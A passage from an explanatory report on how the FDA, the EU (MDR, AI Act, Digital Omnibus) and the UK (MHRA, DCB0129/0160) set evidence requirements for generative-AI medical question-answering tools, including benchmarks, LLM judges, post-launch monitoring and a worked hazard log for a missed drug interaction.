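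Keeping a test secret would help with contamination. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold hidden datasets, run some of the tests or supply expert graders. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed outside laboratories in earlier comments on the FDA's approach. According to RAPS, it argued that these laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand a product well enough to judge it. The second worry is fair, but a developer that holds its own test set can tune its product to the questions. A secret test can still have a faulty answer key or reward shortcuts, so someone has to audit it.

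The FDA suggests that makers set their grading methods and pass marks in advance and use rubrics that follow guidelines or that experts have validated. It also suggests that graders be independent of both the company that sells the product and the company that built the model. Innolitics quotes the FDA as writing that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

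Innolitics, which has argued for automated judges since 2024, reads this sentence as conditional permission to use them. That seems right, but the conditions are strict. A maker whose product runs on GPT-5.4 couldn't use GPT-5.4 to grade it, even though that is the standard judge for HealthBench Professional. A judge that is independent of both companies can still be inaccurate. The three judges that Farrow and colleagues tested came from three different developers, and all were close to chance at detecting wrong thresholds that the rubric didn't mention.

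Innolitics also suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and training a model to annotate the rest. This could work if the 1,000 are a random sample of the 10,000.

These expectations would be hard to meet with weak labels. Kan, for instance, wrote both the system and the rules behind its labels, so the labels used to judge the system are not independent of its developer.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

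A good benchmark score may not carry over to real users and busy clinics, so the FDA suggests a further stage called clinical confirmation. It can take five forms:

| Form | What happens | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The system processes inputs from past patients | How people use the system |
| Shadow deployment | The system runs during live care, but carers don't see its output | Whether anyone understands or follows the advice |
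| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and use the system | Whether people who are really ill behave the same way |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output on real cases, with or without knowing its source | What happens to patients |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow people as they use the system, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harm, unless the study is very large |

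Innolitics presents these forms of evidence in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure, but a later form doesn't always include what an earlier one offers. For example, retrospective evaluation uses real questions, while actors work from invented cases. Actors can, however, reveal problems in conversation that past records can't. The maker of a consumer chatbot would probably need both, because the models in the Oxford-led study did well when tested alone but badly when members of the public used them.

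The FDA says it may not require a prospective study in every case. But of the five forms of evidence, only a prospective study can directly show that using the output helps patients, which is what the IMDRF means by clinical validation. Whether the other four are enough should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how well earlier evidence covers the same use.

Real inputs don't guarantee a good reference standard, because a company could still label them with a keyword search. For open-ended answers, the FDA mentions several possible comparators, including a clinical panel, the median clinician and the care patients would get without the device. It also suggests makers may sometimes have to measure how the clinician and the AI perform together. It gives no sample sizes and asks the public how makers should choose them.

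Makers could also use synthetic data, simulations and virtual patients, especially where real data are scarce. These make it easy to test thousands of rare combinations, such as an unusual drug at each week of pregnancy. The FDA asks how makers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. One important difference is probably how well patients cooperate. A virtual patient that answers every question clearly may make a chatbot look better than it would with a frightened person who leaves out the week of pregnancy and stops replying.

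### The finished product and the model behind it

Under the FDA's proposal, a company would have to test the product in the form users get. A score for the foundation model alone wouldn't be enough, because the instructions, document retrieval, safety filters and screen design can all change the answer. Wu and colleagues, for example, got worse results from finished products than through the programming interface, and Wind and colleagues found large differences between set-ups that used the same models.

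This is difficult for companies that rent a model from someone else, because they may not know what data the developer trained it on, and the developer can change it without asking them. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known medical failures and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to test its own product.

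The proposal relies on developers to volunteer information, and the FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to do so. It asks what would make the file useful. Innolitics thinks the file could give developers an advantage with medical customers. That may be true for companies that compete for those customers, but a developer with a billion ordinary users has little reason to care about that advantage.

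One option for updates is a predetermined change control plan, in which the device maker describes its intended changes in advance and the tests each one must pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. This suits changes the device maker controls, but if the model's developer makes an unannounced change, the device maker first has to notice it. In 2024, Innolitics proposed running the same tests every night to catch such changes.

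### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch if the maker monitors its product more closely afterwards. It describes three methods:

- repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes
- having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers
- watching for declines in performance as the patients, data or model change

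It asks whether AI agents could do some of this work, and how anyone would evaluate those agents.

Innolitics strongly favours requiring less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, and lobbied for this at the 2024 meeting. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product at one moment, and that the cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the change because its clients pay for premarket studies, but its point about changing products is sound.

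Monitoring is much less attractive as a way to discover severe harm. Suppose a system gives severely harmful answers to 0.5% of questions, and clinicians review 100 random answers a month. Even if they recognise every severe error, they have a 39% chance of finding one in the first month:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} = 0.39$$

Reviewers need about six months, or 600 reviews, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one severely harmful answer. At 1,000 questions a day, the system will have given about 900 such answers by then. The maker could have paid for the same 600 reviews before launch, using past patients' questions, without exposing anybody to harmful answers.

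Reviews before launch wouldn't catch a bad update in the fourth month, though. A sensible version of the trade would keep strict tests for severe harm and allow more uncertainty about harms patients can recover from and about things only live use can reveal, such as how often clinicians ignore alerts.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The FDA's guidance already allows data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, while most of the premarket ideas seem to fit existing processes.

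### What people told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, providers and device companies.

Provider groups want developers held responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is convincing for faults in the model, which a small clinic cannot investigate, but weaker for faults in how clinicians use it. Most of the unjustified responses to AI Consult's alerts came from clinicians who followed only part of the advice, and a clinic is better placed than a distant software company to change that.

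The American Medical Association asked for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. At the 2024 hearing, it stressed human oversight of higher-risk uses. This concern already applies in Utah, which is piloting autonomous prescribing. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry quotes the association's Dr. Whyte, who responded to the pilot by insisting that such systems be rigorously evaluated before they enter patient care. The American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that hospitals sent their own recommendations on the last day.

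The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, calls the grid's two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA to keep software that isn't legally a device out of the framework. It warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

Device companies may not welcome the trade Innolitics wants, in which the FDA would require less evidence before launch and more monitoring afterwards. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a device industry trade group, opposed universal monitoring requirements in comments on an earlier FDA request and argued that existing quality rules already cover monitoring. If the FDA required less evidence before launch without adding firm duties afterwards, patients would face more uncertainty and get nothing in return.

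In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026) criticises the paper for not mentioning neurodivergent users. An autistic patient may describe pain in an unusual way or take a vague instruction literally, and testing by age, sex and dialect could miss this. Each added group requires about 300 more clean answers to show a harm rate below 1% for that group. This is a reason to choose groups that a system is likely to misunderstand, rather than rely on the usual demographic categories.

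The FDA appears to have issued no guidance in response by early December 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance, and Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. Until there is guidance, makers of medical chatbots may learn more about the evidence the FDA wants from its next few clearances than from the discussion paper.

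## What evidence do the European Union and the United Kingdom ask for?

The European Union has no counterpart to the US exemption for software that advises clinicians. A company that can launch a reference tool in the United States without filing anything may need a certificate to sell it in the EU. Certificates come from notified bodies, independent organisations that national authorities appoint to assess products such as medical devices.

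### When does an answering tool become a device?

The EU's main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. As in the United States, whether software is a device depends first on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) adds that the software must do more with data than store, transmit or simply look it up, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. The group (MDCG) consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance isn't legally binding.

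A program that finds and displays the official label for ibuprofen performs a simple search, so it isn't a device. A program that reads the label and tells a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant not to take the drug meets both conditions, so it is a device if its maker intends that use.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide, explains that whether device law applies to software depends almost entirely on what the maker claims it does, not on how it works. The products with the most users may therefore have the lightest legal duties. For example, a general chatbot can stay outside device law even if millions of people ask it about their medicines, while a small company that sells the same model as a pregnancy adviser has to produce evidence.

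### Rule 11

The four device classes are I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest risk). Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

Read literally, the rule would put a great deal of medical question answering in class III, because a wrong answer about medicines can kill. The MDCG reads it more mildly. As RAPS explains, the MDCG considers how significant the information is for the decision together with the condition of the patient:

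| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the clinician's decision | Output only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Every cell in the table is class IIa or higher, so a maker can't certify the device by itself. But it can be debatable which column applies. The advice "Avoid trimethoprim in this patient" drives a decision if the doctor is likely to follow it, and only informs one if the doctor checks it first. A maker has an obvious reason to describe its product the second way, and the notified body has to decide whether to believe that description.

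At least one question-answering tool built on a language model has been through this process. In 2025, the German company Validated Medical Information obtained class IIb certification for Prof. Valmed, which answers health professionals' questions from a collection of vetted medical documents. The certificate means that a notified body examined the maker's evidence, but a hospital may not be able to read that evidence itself. The MDR requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a buyer of a class IIb tool has to ask for the test questions, the error rates and the reference standard.

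### What goes into a clinical evaluation

The maker of any device, whatever its class, has to write a clinical evaluation, which collects and assesses the evidence that the device is safe and does what the maker claims. The MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) follows the IMDRF's three-part scheme. For a tool that answers family doctors' questions about medicines, the parts might look like this:

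| Part | What the maker has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The interactions it warns about are real risks | Research papers, professional guidelines |
| Technical performance | The software reliably turns its inputs into the right output | Software tests, curated databases, data from past patients |
| Clinical performance | Doctors get clinically relevant answers for their own patients | Tests with the intended users and patients, usability studies, sometimes a prospective study |

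The maker has to support each claimed benefit separately. If it advertises help with doses, interactions and pregnancy, a good average result across all three isn't enough.

According to the MDCG, a prospective study may be necessary if the output affects treatment or how clinicians manage patients, as it does in most medical question answering. In other situations, a retrospective analysis may be enough if the maker has enough good data from the target population. Class III devices need a clinical investigation, meaning a study on people, unless the maker qualifies for an exception.

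Some makers don't need clinical data, but they have to justify leaving it out based on their risk analysis, taking into account what they claim for the device and what other options patients have. The MDCG gives the example of software that outlines organs on CT scans. Doctors already know the normal shape and size of organs, so technical tests and a usability study with the intended users can be enough. In another MDCG example, however, the maker of a sleep app claims that it predicts how well a breathing treatment will work. Nobody has established that link, so the maker has to test it on existing patient data.

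The maker of a reference tool will want it to be treated like the first example, on the grounds that it only finds what guidelines already contain. This argument would be reasonable for a tool that displays the relevant page. It is much weaker for a tool that writes its own answer, because a doctor can't see which warning is missing from a fluent paragraph, whereas a radiologist can see that an outline is badly drawn.

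### Could a weak-label benchmark count?

A weak-label benchmark could support part of the technical evidence. It can show that the software finds the right drug label, copies a dose correctly, or abstains when it has no documents. A rule can check these properties about as well as a person can.

Such a benchmark would be harder to present as a curated database, which the MDCG accepts as a source of technical evidence. The MDCG defines a curated database as a collection that people create and update "with a great deal of human effort", by consulting, checking and combining existing sources. A regulator's collection of drug labels probably qualifies, but answers that a script derives from it don't automatically qualify too. A maker could address this by having pharmacists review the answers, but the answers would then no longer be weak labels.

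To show clinical performance, the maker has to test the software for its intended use, in the intended population and setting, and with every intended group of users. A weak-label score is almost no evidence of clinical performance, because benchmarks don't involve users and most don't involve patients.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body. That covers software in class IIa and above. Three of the duties for high-risk systems bear directly on testing:

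- Test data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The maker also has to document how it labelled them.
- The system has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the maker has to state the accuracy and how it measured it in the instructions for use.
- People have to be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance and overriding its output.

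The first duty is the hardest to meet with weak labels. Researchers found the errors in MedCalc-Bench's answer key with little help from physicians, so a maker whose key had as many errors could hardly claim to have removed them as far as possible. But the Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require experts to label anything.

The accuracy requirement doesn't set a minimum score either. A maker could declare 90% agreement with an answer key without mentioning severe harm, although its risk analysis under device law should cover such harm.

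Oversight is hardest to arrange for a chatbot that patients use alone. A hospital can assign a trained person to watch a system, but a private user is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no oversight duties. The maker would have to build the safeguards into the product, for example by passing certain questions to a nurse.

### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026):

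| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before their compliance date have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though few makers of language-model products could avoid substantial modifications for long.

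The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so an AI feature that only assists users or improves convenience doesn't make a product high-risk. This could help the maker of an infusion pump with a chatbot that explains the manual, but it doesn't help if the chatbot is itself the medical device.

The AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. Parliament wanted to move them into device law, according to MedTech Europe, an industry association, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both laws to apply in parallel and prevailed. Parliament prevailed on machinery. For other products, including devices, the Commission can now limit particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equivalent protection.

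Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out that a single integrated assessment is meant to cover both laws. It also warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. If few of them have it by August 2028, manufacturers could have to wait for an assessment.

### The proposed reform of device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices automatically, and the Commission would have to adopt a further act to apply them.

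Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* opposed the same transfer when Parliament's committees considered it for the Omnibus. The campaign group argued that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that give it meaning. Team-NB was less worried about that version because it expected the requirements to reappear in device law. Both could be right, depending on whether someone writes the requirements back in. Without them, makers would still have to carry out a clinical evaluation, but no law would specifically require them to use representative test data with as few labelling errors as possible.

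*EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the proposal would also change how software is classified. This may matter more than the transfer, because a tool that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body. Since high-risk status under the AI Act depends on outside assessment, the tool would lose that status too.

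The reform isn't law yet. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomed the committee's text. Both groups have a commercial interest, since testing organisations sell the checks and manufacturers pay for them. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, had asked for more guidance within the existing framework and for stable laws.

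In June the Council still needed more work to agree its position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that negotiations between the institutions could start at the end of the year. A company planning a launch for 2028 therefore can't yet know which version of the rules will apply.

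### Britain's older rules

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took full effect. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, but Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement older EU directives. Those directives predate most medical software and contain nothing like Rule 11. Software that only gives written advice can therefore be in class I, where the maker declares its own product compliant and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so the same tool could reach British doctors with a notified body's certificate or with no outside assessment.

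The MHRA said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a model adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

The MHRA started the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out what evidence newer products need. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators test a product together under supervision before settling how the rules should apply. Two products in the first group used language models. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, and a Philips product drafts the conclusion of a radiology report. The pilot looked at invented statements in the output of such products, how well AI systems can explain their output, and how to monitor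 them after launch. A second round in 2025 included software that writes clinical notes.

The Airlock can show regulators where a test method fails, but taking part doesn't certify a product, and a handful of volunteers can't show how well the rest of the market performs.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and researcher, chairs the commission, and its recommendations are due in 2026.

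### A missed interaction in the hazard log

The English health service has its own safety standards for software, which apply whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, and DCB0160 is for the hospitals and practices that deploy the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The method resembles ISO 14971.

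Suppose a company sells family doctors a tool that answers questions about prescribing. A doctor asks what to give a patient with a urinary infection, and the tool suggests trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. The patient already takes methotrexate for arthritis. Both drugs interfere with the body's use of folate, and together they can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells, which can be fatal.

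The company's first entry might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends trimethoprim without warning about methotrexate |
| Possible harm | Bone marrow failure, death |
| Cause 1 | The tool fails to retrieve the warning or leaves it out |
| Cause 2 | A hospital prescribes the methotrexate, and it isn't on the family doctor's record |
| Control 1 | A separate, rule-based program checks every suggested drug against the record |
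| Control 2 | The tool asks about hospital medicines before it gives any advice |

The officer needs numbers to judge the likelihood, and the ones here are invented. Say the practices ask 400 questions a year about patients with a serious potential interaction, and in 40 of these the other drug is missing from the record. When both drugs are on the record, the tool misses 10% of the interactions, and the checking program catches 95% of those misses. When the other drug is missing, the tool misses every interaction, but the question about hospital medicines reveals the missing drug in 30 of the 40 cases.

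| Cause | Missed warnings a year, no controls | With both controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tool overlooks a recorded drug | 36 | about 2 |
| Drug missing from the record | 40 | about 10 |
| **Total** | **76** | **about 12** |

Most of the remaining risk comes from incomplete records. A benchmark with complete patient histories wouldn't detect this risk, and a better language model wouldn't fix it. The interaction alerts in the practice's ordinary prescribing software rely on the same incomplete records, so the officer shouldn't count them as a separate safeguard against cause 2.

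The log needs evidence for each of these figures. The company could test the tool's 10% and the checker's 95% by running the finished product on real medication lists, with pharmacists deciding which interactions matter. It would have to watch doctors use the tool to test the question about hospital medicines, since some will click past the question. Only the practices can find out how many drugs are missing from their records, by comparing those records with hospital letters, so the deploying organisation needs its own log under DCB0160.

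A weak-label benchmark can also help here. A script could generate thousands of drug pairs from an interaction database and run them overnight. Any failure that a pharmacist confirms becomes a new cause in the log. But a run with no failures wouldn't justify a low likelihood rating, for the same reasons that it wouldn't prove clinical performance in the EU.

The officer then scores the risk. The example matrix that accompanies the standards combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood to give a score from 1 to 5. The death of one patient counts as "major" in severity, and the deaths of several count as "catastrophic".

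| Likelihood of harm | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

With 12 missed warnings a year, "very low" would be hard to defend, but "low" might be fair, because some doctors will remember the interaction and some patients will come to no harm. If the officer calls the severity major, the score is 3, which is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. If the officer calls it catastrophic, the score is 4, and the company has to add more controls. Catastrophic seems right for software that can repeat one mistake across many practices, but an officer used to thinking about one patient at a time could easily choose major.

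In the safety case, the officer argues that the company has identified the causes, that each control works as often as the log assumes, and that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The officer cites a test report or study for each claim. Neither standard specifies how many cases to test or who should label them, so a reader may not be able to tell a weak safety case from a strong one without reading the test reports.

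### Europe and Britain compared

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reference standard? | The maker; a notified body reviews it for class IIa and above | The maker; in class I, no outside body reviews it before sale |
| Are real patient data required? | Usually, unless the maker can justify non-clinical evidence | Device law also expects a clinical evaluation; the health-service standards don't prescribe a type of study |
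| What happens after a model update? | The maker considers new clinical validation for each release and justifies any decision to skip it | The maker and the deploying organisation review their hazard logs and safety cases |

Neither the EU nor the UK has an official set of questions or answers for medical chatbots. The AI Act encourages developing benchmarks, and Orrick notes that the Commission now has to request technical standards that cover the Act and product law together. Until those standards exist, a European buyer relies on the notified body's judgement of the manufacturer's answer key. In England, a hospital's own clinical safety officer may be the first person outside the manufacturer to look at the answer key.

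The EU's written requirements for patient data are stricter than the UK's, but their exception leaves much for the manufacturer and the notified body to negotiate. An advantage of the British standards is that, unlike the MDR, they require the organisation using the software to examine its own records, staff and patients.

EU makers also need their notified body's agreement to substantial changes. In both systems, a review starts only once the maker knows about a change, so a supplier's unannounced update to a rented model can go unreviewed. Innolitics proposed nightly tests to catch such changes, and weak labels are good enough for those tests.

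The World Health Organization would go further than either system. Its 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. It recommends that governments require independent audits of these models after release if they are widely used. The auditors would publish their findings, with separate results by age, race and disability. The guidance isn't binding, and each government would choose the audit questions and answers.
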